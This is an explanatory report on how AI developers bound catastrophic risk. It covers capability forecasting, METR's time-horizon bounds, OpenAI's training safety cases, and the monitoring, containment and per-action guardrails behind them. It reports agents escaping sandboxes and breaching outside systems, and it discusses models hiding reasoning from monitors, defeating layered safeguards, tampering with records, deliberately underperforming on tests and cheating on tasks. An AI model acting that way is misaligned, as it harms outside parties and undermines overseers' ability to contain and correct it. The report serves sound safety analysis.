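If both exponents are 0.3, the combined exponent is 0.15, and four times as much computation reduces the part of the loss above *E* by about 19%.

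Getting a good estimate takes a lot of work. Lourie, Cho and their colleagues fitted the law to models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters, then checked it on a model with 268 million. The result depended mostly on how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. They could see no law with four combinations, could see it but not extrapolate well with 64, and needed 256 to extrapolate accurately. Two influential studies, from 2020 and 2022, disagreed about whether parameters should grow faster than data, and later researchers traced the disagreement to choices of method that matter most for small models.

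Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, even with thorough tuning. Large models are less sensitive to their settings, which helps a frontier developer that extrapolates from models close in size to the next one. Such a developer can probably put a reasonable bound on the loss, but a low loss is not itself harmful, so the developer still has to work out what the model will be able to do.

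### From loss to abilities

Loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, so the same small fall could come from a slight improvement everywhere or a large improvement in a few skills. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how performance at particular tasks changes with loss. They found that performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

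Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that these are hard to predict because smaller models all perform about the same. This pattern can arise when a task requires many steps to succeed. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each of which the model completes independently with the same probability. At 50% per step, the whole attack succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 90%, 35% of the time. Scoring each step reveals steady progress that looks like a sudden jump from near zero when an evaluator records only complete attacks.

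It is therefore sensible to require any forecast of this kind to use scores that give partial credit for individual steps. But Lourie, Cho and their colleagues note that choosing a measure carefully removes only some of the irregularity. An evaluator also has to know what the steps are, which is difficult for a kind of attack that no one has carried out.

More promisingly, research has found that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). A developer could therefore bound the risk of a cheaper model by pointing to a tested model with the same training data and an equal or lower loss. This argument also assumes that abilities don't decline as loss falls.

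Comparison with an existing model of similar loss does not work for a frontier model, which developers build to reach a lower loss than any before it. The comparison also stops working when the data change. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) cites research on translation in which the choice of pretraining data strongly affected how performance improved with scale. And the developer can't infer from a similar loss after pretraining how much the model will gain from the later stages of training.

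### How far off forecasts have been

An analyst can also extend the trend in benchmark scores instead of starting from loss. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of doing this on 38 models. They fitted each method to older models and checked its predictions for newer ones. The best method used a model's release date to predict a general ability score, and that score to predict the benchmark result. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points. Replacing the release date with training compute increased the error to 10.5 points, perhaps because release dates also reflect better algorithms.

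For agents, the researchers used the second-best method, which had a typical error of 9.5 points and needed only public data. They predicted that by January 2026 a simple agent would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. If forecasting errors followed a bell curve, an analyst could add about 16 points to get an upper bound of 70% with 95% confidence. But the researchers predicted 87% for agents with the best publicly known scaffolds, so the added 16 points would have covered less than half of the difference between the two forecasts.

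Pimpale and colleagues had already seen how much a scaffold affects results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. They call the lower forecast "conservative" because it is unlikely to overstate progress. An upper bound must be unlikely to understate progress, so a developer who uses a published "conservative" forecast should check whether it is more likely to be too low or too high.

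The forecasts were also very uncertain. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, in about December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Someone who wants a bound must plan for the early end, which was only six months after they published. The interval may still be too narrow, since some of their checks covered only two months and nearly all of their data predates models trained to reason at length before answering.

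Newer work has not solved the problem. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 predicted benchmark scores from written descriptions of the tests and was wrong by nearly 15 points on average. It was better at predicting which of two scores would be higher. This could help a developer choose what to test first, but a correct ranking does not set an upper bound on either score.

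*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) examined forecasts of a training run from its early results. On stretches where progress had stalled, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still predicted a gain of more than 1% in 81% of its answers, compared with 25% for LC-PFN, a program built to extrapolate learning curves. GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions were worse overall with the full context of the run than with the curve alone. For a bound, predicting gains that don't happen errs on the side of caution, but a forecaster that predicts gains almost everywhere is little help in telling when a real one is coming.

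Test results also become less informative with age when the model stays the same, because the questions change. According to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), errors in predicting a model's next monthly score on a coding benchmark were more than twice as large when the latest available result was 12 months old as when it was one month old. A developer should therefore measure the current model again shortly before relying on the result, even if the model has not changed.

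### Gains that a limit on compute misses

A limit on raw computation is easy to check but does not limit a model's abilities, because algorithms improve. Barnett and Thiergart point out that dangerous abilities could appear with no increase in computation. Laws that apply only above a fixed amount of training computation have the same weakness.

Effective compute is meant to solve this, but it depends on an estimate of how much more efficient algorithms have become. Suppose a developer limits its next run to four times the effective compute of the last one, six months earlier. It believes that its algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or about 1.7 times in six months, so it uses 2.3 times as many calculations. If efficiency in fact grew fivefold a year, the run has 5.2 times the effective compute of the last one and exceeds the limit without anyone noticing. To get a bound,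 the developer has to use the highest plausible efficiency gain, which is hardest to estimate for the algorithms it is about to introduce.

A model's abilities can also grow after its initial training, through better tools, further training or more computation spent on each answer. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 33% to 62.2% without a new model. If such gains are still possible after release, the margin has to cover all those that could occur before the next test.

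### METR's six-month bound on OpenAI's models

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it also bounded the risk from models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months. It was concerned with systems that could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or could survive and acquire resources independently of people. Either kind of system might become dangerous before its public release.

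METR started from the model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It resampled its data many times to get plausible pairs of values for the current time horizon and its growth rate across OpenAI's models. In each sample, it extended the trend from 60 days before the release, because OpenAI might have been using a similar model internally by then. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the samples, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR also thought most other ways of extending the trend would stay below 20 hours, a level it still considered too low for either danger. For example, it argued that a tenfold speed-up would require almost full automation, since people would otherwise spend more than a tenth of their original working time checking the AI's code.

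This is a bounding analysis with a stated ceiling and date. Sampling the two uncertainties together also avoided combining the worst value of each. METR also changed how it defined the limits of its claim. Its earlier assessment of GPT-5 had covered further development as long as abilities improved no more than they had between o3 and GPT-5. METR acknowledged that this was circular, because it assumed a limit on the improvement in question. A condition about time or computation, by contrast, can be checked beforehand.

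The bound did not cover exceptional breakthroughs in algorithms or unusually large increases in computation. These are the events most likely to break a trend, and METR gave no probability for them. METR had been making such projections for only about eight months. Outsiders also cannot check the confidential information that OpenAI gave METR in support of the 20-hour ceiling.

The bound seems to have held at first, since METR measured a time horizon of about 6.5 hours for OpenAI's later GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Aigazine, a website about AI. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, after the six months were over, but METR's 60-day allowance implies that OpenAI might have had a similar model in April. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is within the bound if METR counts cheating as failure and far above it if METR excludes those attempts, so nobody can say with confidence whether the bound held.

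The bound clearly did not hold for other developers, though METR had not claimed it would. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview existed by early April 2026, and The Decoder reported that it was the first model to score above 16 hours, where METR's measurements are unreliable. An upper bound based on one company's past can be too low for a competitor that is ahead or moving faster.

### Starting from 16 hours

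The same kind of calculation is much less informative for a model like Mythos Preview. Let *H* be the current time horizon, *t* the time until the next test and *D* the time in which the horizon doubles. If the trend continues, the future time horizon is

*H* × 2^(*t*/*D*).

METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon to be at least 16 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 55 hours. The value of *D* depends on the period and the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, gives about seven months for the period since 2019. METR has also found a faster recent trend of about four months, and its January 2026 update gives 89 days for the period since 2024. The table shows the time horizon after six months (183 days).

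| Doubling time | Starting from 16 hours | Starting from 55 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 29 hours | 100 hours |
| 4 months | 45 hours | 156 hours |
| 89 days | 67 hours | 229 hours |

From the lower starting point of 16 hours, the two faster trends give 45 and 67 hours, which differ by a factor of about 1.5. Raising the starting point to 55 hours multiplies every result by 3.4, equivalent to about seven extra months of progress at the four-month rate. For forecasts shorter than about 19 months, uncertainty about the present model matters more than uncertainty about which of the two faster trends will hold.

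Suppose a developer regards 120 hours as dangerous. Starting from 16 hours, it could go ahead for six months under any of the three trends. Starting from 55 hours, it could go ahead only by assuming the slowest trend, which would be hard to defend after two years of faster growth. The developer would learn more from a better measurement of its current model than from another study of the trend.

That measurement is missing. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR labels values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder adds that METR does not consider these values robust enough for extrapolation. The 55 hours is therefore a weak upper bound on the starting point, and the 229 hours is an even weaker one on the result. In an earlier note, METR (2026) said that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction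 but were wider for newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

The growth rate is also uncertain. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. Starting from 16 hours, this change alone raises the six-month projection from 51 hours to 67. The estimate also depends on where the trend starts. Using METR's data, Poleg reports a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series but 129 days since 2023. A cautious analyst would use the shortest well-supported value and check whether growth is still accelerating.

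Scores on other tests can help estimate the starting point. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) used Mythos Preview's scores on other benchmarks to estimate a time horizon of 16 hours, close to the minimum METR later published. But those scores came from the finished model. A developer deciding whether to start training would have to predict them first, which adds another source of error.

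None of these figures applies automatically to hacking or biology. METR measures mostly software and research tasks, and it has found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires a model to operate a computer by sight. The starting point and growth rate for a threat model therefore need to come from tasks like the ones it involves.

### Developers behind the frontier

The argument is easier for a company whose models trail the best, because stronger models already exist and other people have tested and used them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for such a company. It treats a model as safe to develop and release, at least with respect to catastrophic risks, if it meets three conditions:

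- It scores below set limits on general benchmarks, which the company places conservatively below the best results of early 2024.
- It scores below limits on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, which the company places well below the scores of human experts and reference models.
- The company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

The last condition covers a model that is unimpressive in general but dangerous in one field. The draft leaves the limits blank and lists reference scores to help the company choose them. On ProtocolQA, for example, human experts score 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 57.4%.

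The company also fits scaling laws to its own results to estimate how much computation would take a model past the limits. It shares these estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. The company uses the forecasts only to decide when to prepare, because tests of each new model show whether it has crossed a limit. An error in a forecast is therefore less serious than it would be if the company relied on the forecasts to skip the tests.

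Once a model crosses a limit, stricter rules apply. Before training a leading model further, the company must write a safety case showing that the planned increase will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. An outside organisation must approve the safety case. The company repeats its full evaluations for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. It also repeats them at least every six months to catch gains from tools and further training. If the company can't rule out a dangerous ability, it must add the safeguards or stop.

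If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, it more than quadruples in the six months between scheduled tests, so a model that starts at a quarter of the threshold could pass it before the next test. METR cautions that the stricter rules may not be adequate for companies building the most advanced models. Even a company the approach was written for can keep the form of the argument but lose most of its caution by filling in the blank scores with generous limits.

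### How late the tests might be

Testing again limits the damage from a bad forecast only if the tests detect a dangerous ability soon after it appears. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of the delay. They put all dangers on a single scale, on which *y* is the AI system's true level. The tests never report a danger that isn't there, but they can miss one, so the highest level they detect is at most *y*. If the tests have a constant sensitivity *k*, the probability that they detect nothing above some lower level *z* is

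e^(−*k*(*y* − *z*)).

In one example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the true level rises by one each period. With sensitive tests (*k* = 2), evaluators take half a period on average to notice that a system has crossed the threshold. With tests a quarter as sensitive, they take one and a half periods on average, and there is a nearly 10% chance that they still haven't noticed when the system reaches the top of the scale.

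The results are worse if the evaluators run out of hard tests. Suppose sensitivity falls to 0.1 for dangers above level 6. The chance of missing the crossing entirely is then about 10% for the team with better tests and 40% for the other. If the threshold lies well above level 6, both teams have more than an 80% chance of missing it. Evaluators are in a similar position because METR has too few long tasks. They have good measurements at the levels models have already passed but poor ones at the levels that matter next.

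A developer can also use the formula to calculate how large a margin it needs. Suppose the tests detect dangers up to level 3. At 95% confidence, the true level is at most 3 + 3/*k*, which is 4.5 for the more sensitive tests and 9 for the less sensitive ones. If the threshold is 5, the developer with the less sensitive tests cannot justify any further step. The developer with the more sensitive tests can continue for half a period before testing again, because the true level might reach 5 by then.

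These numbers only illustrate the reasoning, since nobody knows *k* for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and found it difficult to infer how sensitive the tests were. Real dangers also don't fall on a single scale. A model that deliberately underperforms would also reduce the tests' sensitivity just when its abilities became dangerous.

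Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. If evaluators test only near the current level, they underestimate the danger by a growing amount. If they test only at the threshold, they don't see models approaching it. Bova and colleagues expect competition to make both kinds of testing harder, because companies racing to release models leave less time to build tests. If models are approaching a threshold and earlier tests have underestimated their danger, they suggest that governments consider requiring developers to scale up models in small steps, which would give evaluators time to catch up.

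## Can limits on a model's actions supply the bound when its abilities are unknown?

Limits on a model's actions can supply a bound only if the developer can show that they would hold against a model stronger than any it has tested. In 2026, OpenAI began relying on this kind of argument for the safety of its training runs, and in the same year its models twice got past limits it had relied on. Researchers have derived a mathematical bound on the risk of each action an AI agent proposes, but they have tried it only in a small simulated game.

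### Assuming that the model might try

An inability argument needs tasks the model fails, and METR is running short of those for the best models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists inability as one of four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. In another, which relies on control measures, the developer accepts that the model may be able to cause a catastrophe, assumes that it might try, and argues that little harm could get past the safeguards.

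Suppose the model makes one harmful attempt. Let *s* be the probability that the attempt gets past every safeguard, and *D* the most damage it could then do. The expected damage from the attempt is at most

*s* × *D*.

The developer needs upper bounds on both values. It assumes the model will try, so it doesn't need to know how likely that is.

A company can inspect and attack its own safeguards before a training run, when there is no new model to test. But *s* still depends on the model, because safeguards that stop one model may not stop a more capable one. Uncertainty about the model's abilities therefore creates uncertainty about the safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out of its research systems. If they fail, a slightly stronger model will probably fail too. A sudden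 jump in ability would invalidate this assumption, as it would invalidate a forecast.

### OpenAI's safety case for a training run

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Many of these tasks give the model tools, so it can do harm before any decision to release it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that no such frontier run should continue without structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

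The technical guidelines have three parts. The examples in the table come from a report in The Indian Express.

| Part | What OpenAI recommends | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Check training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and penalise models that get high scores by exploiting a faulty task | Makes harmful attempts rarer |
| Containment | Attack the sandboxes (sealed computing environments) with copies of the model saved during training | Makes an attempt less likely to get out |
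| Monitoring | Watch agents' actions live, alert a person on call, and pause the run automatically | Shortens the time an attempt can continue |

OpenAI also recommends never showing automated graders the model's written reasoning. A model that loses points for what its reasoning reveals may learn to hide it, and monitors that read the reasoning would then miss more.

Alignment training may reduce the risk considerably, but it can't lower a bound that assumes the model will try to cause harm. OpenAI partly follows this logic. Its account of 18 November divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by OpenAI employees, and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next. During research, OpenAI depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it cannot yet be sure of the model's alignment. Later it depends more on alignment and on controls in the wider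 system. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, notes that employees can give a model access to much of the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. By then OpenAI is no longer arguing mainly that the model cannot reach anything valuable, so containment no longer provides much of a bound.

According to a summary by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, the guidelines also require staff to record their dissents in a pre-mortem, where they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve the run. Dissent helps because the person who made an optimistic assumption may be the last to notice it. Mowshowitz would also let the board and ordinary technical staff block a run, so that people at more than one level can stop it.

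OpenAI turned part of this into a working rule within weeks. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. The rule ensures that a safety case exists, but the protection it gives depends on the argument in the safety case and on how readily the approvers refuse.

### Two containment assumptions that proved false

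CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that in July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An analyst who relied on that isolation would have estimated zero damage to outsiders.

Monitoring also had a gap. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had focused monitoring on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored all other jobs that used tools. The July agents were in an evaluation, which fell into neither category. Any monitor has a 100% miss rate on jobs it doesn't watch, and a developer who leaves those jobs out of the calculation makes the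 same error as one who omits a threat model.

OpenAI paused some of its work and rebuilt its research systems. In August it wrote that it had designed the new network controls so that no single compromised job or service could give a model access to the internet. It was still putting some of the new requirements in place. On 20 September a model in training reached the live internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

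This time, monitoring limited the consequences after another safeguard failed, as OpenAI intends it to. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the safety case for that run would still have been wrong if its bound depended on the model having no internet access.

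OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company built the system already knowing what had happened in July, and recorded agents can't react to being watched. The 30-hour margin is also specific to those agents, and a more capable model might need far less time to carry out a similar breach.

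#### Turning a response time into a bound

Monitoring can cap the damage a model does by limiting how long it can act. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A system called Control Room blocks further output from the model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests.

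Together these steps take just over an hour. If a model could do at most $2 million of damage an hour (an invented figure), *D* would be a little over $2 million. But the alert and review times are targets that people and software have to meet, and the hour begins only once the monitoring detects something. If it detects nothing, the calculation sets no limit on the damage. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent results for Control Room, or figures on how often Control Room has stopped a job.

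### When layers of protection multiply

OpenAI describes its approach as defence in depth, meaning that if one layer fails, others should prevent or limit the harm. If three layers each miss one harmful attempt in ten, and their failures are independent, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three.

Now suppose that in 2% of attempts, the model has found a method that defeats all three layers at once. In the remaining attempts the layers fail independently, at a rate that keeps each layer's overall miss rate at 10%. The chance that an attempt gets past all three is then about 2.05%, roughly 20 times higher than before. A fourth layer with the same miss rate and the same weakness would reduce it only to about 2.00%. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still miss 10% of attempts, so the developer has to attack the whole system at once.

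Common causes of safeguard failure are easy to find in AI development. A model that is unusually good at hacking may be able to both escape a sandbox and disable the software that monitors it. A model that can reason without writing its reasoning down could mislead both its alignment tests and the monitor. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If the defending model has the same blind spots as the model it guards, their errors will tend to coincide.

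Some layers cannot multiply the protection of an earlier layer because they cannot catch what it missed. OpenAI's monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators. Suppose the detectors miss one harmful attempt in ten. If the investigators see only the cases the detectors pass on, the whole system misses at least one in ten, however good the investigators are. The investigators weed out false alarms, which lets the developer make the detectors more sensitive.

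A training run can also give a model many chances. With three independent layers and a 1-in-1,000 chance per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 63%. The developer can avoid most of this risk by treating a blocked attempt as a reason to stop. Suppose one of the three layers is a monitor that notices nine attempts in ten, and the developer halts the run the first time it notices one. The chance that harm ever gets through is then

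0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.9),

or about 1 in 900, however long the run lasts. This supports a change that Mowshowitz wants in OpenAI's guidelines. He would count an attempt, or even an intention, as a misalignment incident, whether or not a safeguard prevented it.

### A list of safeguards and a safety case

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's list is good and that the company would be far safer if it did everything on it, but not that this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about what he calls "the enumeration pattern" in the item on residual risks, where developers try to list everything that could still go wrong. A capable model may find a route the developers didn't list.

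His objection is sound as a point about bounds, because a list of the precautions a developer has taken doesn't show that the remaining risk is below a stated level, as a safety case must. OpenAI's guidelines could help show this if the company published an acceptable level of risk, a measured failure rate for each safeguard, and evidence about how the failures are related. A record of runs without an escape would strengthen the case only slowly, as with a run of failed tests, and the count has to start again whenever the models or the containment change substantially.

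Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that anyone knows how to take the first steps of a safety analysis for a highly capable AI, which are to draw a boundary around the system, state the conditions in which it will operate, and define harm. If the boundary is too small, the argument omits some risks, and if it is too large, the developer has to answer for things it can't control. In the July incident, for example, the agents' surroundings were supposed to be a closed test environment, but by the end they included another company's computers. Engineers usually exclude from their analysis contrived conditions that the system was not designed for, but a capable model can create those conditions itself.

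Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He was discussing proposals that would require a company to satisfy outside auditors or halt development. Since there is no settled method, he expects that the judgements would be confusing and disputed, that commercial pressure would decide them, and that companies would then carry on as before with a stamp of approval.

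Westover's claim seems too strong for a short training run on an isolated computer cluster, where the developer can at least check the few connections to the outside. The claim is much more persuasive for a model with access to the internet and a company's code. He also points out that no limit on a model's actions can bound the harm from theft, because thieves who copy the developer's algorithms or the model itself can use them without the safeguards.

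Outside assessors may make the judgements less arbitrary. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo will send six people for four months to test four claims, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
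- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The other claims depend heavily on the fourth. A search that finds no attempts is good evidence only if the searchers would have recognised one, so an error about hidden reasoning could undermine both the second and third claims. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

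### Damage that a developer could pay for

No developer can reduce *s* to zero, so someone has to decide how much damage to outsiders is tolerable. The security researcher Sean Heelan complained that OpenAI assumes its training must happen and aims to keep incidents to a minimum. He would allow the training only if the company could guarantee not to interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. If that guarantee makes it hard to train well, he considers that the company's problem.

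Mowshowitz disagrees in part. He would accept some expected interference if the damage were limited to well within what OpenAI could pay, and the company did pay, but he would see the situation very differently if the damage had no such limit and a run might wreck the internet.

Meeting his condition depends mostly on *D*. In an invented example, nearly every escape costs outsiders $10 million, but one in 10,000 costs them $1 trillion. The rare case adds $100 million to the average cost of an escape, ten times as much as the ordinary escapes add. The developer could pay for the ordinary escapes but not for the rare one, so its record of settling claims would be little evidence that it could cover the risk. To meet Mowshowitz's condition, the developer would have to show that the rare case cannot happen, for instance because the model has no route to systems that many other people depend on.

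Compensation also doesn't fully answer Heelan. The businesses exposed to the risk have not agreed to it, and money can't replace a life lost because a hospital's computers failed. Compensation can reasonably justify accepting lost working hours and repair bills, provided the developer agrees to pay before the run and the victims can find out who was responsible.

### Bounding the risk of each action

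OpenAI's safeguards bound what might happen over a whole run. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to bound the risk of each action. A guardrail would check every action that an agent proposes and reject it if the probability of harm might be too high. The developer would need to know what the proposed action would do, but not what the agent is capable of.

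Several theories of the world may fit the evidence but disagree about the danger. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the members' theories fit the evidence equally well, the committee can be sure not to underestimate the risk by adopting the highest probability of harm that any member gives. In practice some theories fit better than others, so the guardrail has to weigh each theory by its posterior probability, which is proportional to how likely the theory seemed at the start multiplied by how well it predicted the data.

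Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder on a company's server. The figures are invented.

| Theory | Plausibility | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files are duplicates | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Some programs still use the files | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| The folder holds the only copy of customer records | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

Adding the products gives an average probability of harm of about 16%. If the limit is 25%, a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. Bengio and colleagues instead pick the theory with the largest product, a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, and use its probability of harm as the bound. In this example that probability is 90%, so their guardrail rejects the action.

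#### With independent data

The method guarantees that, as data accumulate, the correct theory will eventually become and remain the most plausible. This holds if each observation comes independently from the same unchanging source, the correct theory is on the list with a plausibility above zero, and all the theories make different predictions.

Let *w* be the plausibility of the correct theory and *h* the probability of harm under it, and let *w*′ and *h*′ be the same values for the cautious theory. The cautious theory has the largest product of the two values, so *w*′ × *h*′ ≥ *w* × *h*. Once the correct theory is the most plausible, *w* ≥ *w*′. Both inequalities can hold only if *h*′ ≥ *h*, so the cautious theory does not understate the risk.

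Bengio and colleagues prove that this point arrives, but not when it does. Suppose a little more evidence lowers the plausibility of the customer-records theory to 0.05 and raises that of the duplicates theory to 0.65. The theory about programs now has the largest product, the bound falls to 20%, and the guardrail allows the deletion. If the folder does hold the only copy of the records, the true probability of harm is 90%. The guarantee did not yet apply, because there were too few data, but the user cannot know that.

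#### When the agent changes what it sees

Data from a working agent are not independent, since each action affects what it observes next. The correct theory may then never become the most plausible. Bengio and colleagues can still show that its plausibility is unlikely to collapse. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, it never falls below *δ* times its starting value *p*. It follows that, with the same probability,

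true probability of harm ≤ largest product ÷ (*δ* × *p*).

This bound is often useless. If the three theories about the folder started out equally plausible and *δ* is 5%, the original table gives a bound of 0.09 ÷ (0.05 × 1/3), or 5.4, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

In a better version, the guardrail ranks the theories by plausibility and shortlists each one that has at least a fraction *α* of the combined plausibility of itself and everything ranked above it. If *α* is less than *δ* × *p*, the correct theory stays on the shortlist at all times with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The highest probability of harm under any shortlisted theory is therefore a bound. In the example, *α* has to be below about 0.017. The customer-records theory then stays on the shortlist even when its plausibility falls to 0.05, so the guardrail still blocks the deletion.

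This general guarantee is weaker than the independent-data result because it always leaves a chance *δ* of error, but it applies from the first observation. To choose *α*, the user needs a lower bound on how plausible the correct theory was at the start, without knowing which theory is correct.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tried the guardrails in a simulated game where an agent has ten possible actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determines which features earn a point. The agent's reward is its points plus random noise. The 1,024 possible rules are equally plausible at the start. If the reward in any turn exceeds a certain level, a machine explodes and the game ends, so seeking a high reward conflicts with safety. A game lasts at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

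With a very low *α*, the shortlist guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. With *α* close to 1, it rejected almost nothing, so explosions were frequent. Settings in between performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail based on the independent-data result was also very cautious, even though the data in the game were not independent.

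To be 95% sure of keeping the correct rule on the shortlist, *α* would have to be below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.00005. The guarantee therefore applies only when the guardrail is so cautious that it leaves the agent little to do. With a larger *α*, the guardrail still overestimated harm more often than the theory guaranteed. But for actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, it usually underestimated the danger. The overestimates came mostly from safer actions, so a developer who checked only the overall error rate would miss the underestimates for dangerous ones.

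A limit on each action also lets risk build up over many actions. Even a guardrail given the correct rule permitted many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. If every action carried that much risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be about 93%. An AI agent that takes 10,000 actions would need a limit of one in a million on each to keep the total chance of harm below 1%.

### What the mathematical bound depends on

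All the guarantees assume that the correct theory is on the list. The game meets this assumption because the researchers wrote all 1,024 rules, but nobody can write down every theory of how a software command might affect the world. If the correct theory is missing, more data will favour whichever listed theory best predicts the observations, and that theory may still be wrong about a harm that has not happened yet. Castle Bravo's designers would have gained nothing from choosing their most pessimistic theory if all their theories treated lithium-7 as inert.

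The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues leave this open, but suggest that a system could consider several interpretations of a written rule and weigh their plausibility. They also describe a problem that data can't solve. A theory that predicts when harm occurs and a theory that predicts when the records show harm fit the evidence equally well as long as the records are accurate. An agent could then satisfy the second theory by tampering with the records. A sufficiently cautious shortlist would contain both theories, so the guardrail could block the first attempt at tampering if tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

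The third obstacle is computation. Calculating the plausibility of 1,024 rules is simple, but a full theory of an AI agent's surroundings would be too large to handle, and the search for a cautious theory has to finish before each action. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the answers quickly, but its estimates will contain errors that the proof does not cover.

An agent can make those errors matter more than their average frequency suggests. Suppose the network wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. An agent that can try 50,000 variations of a harmful action would find, on average, about five that pass, and could submit one of those. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

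## What have developers' risk reports argued, and did the arguments hold up?

METR has reviewed four of Anthropic's risk reports, in whole or in part, and agreed each time that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought that Anthropic had failed to support its conclusion in one report and had understated how much AI was speeding up its research in another. The conclusions mostly held up because the models were still far from being able to cause a catastrophe, so an error in one premise rarely mattered. Errors did matter for Anthropic's claim about research speed, which had almost no margin.

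### The pilot report of 2025

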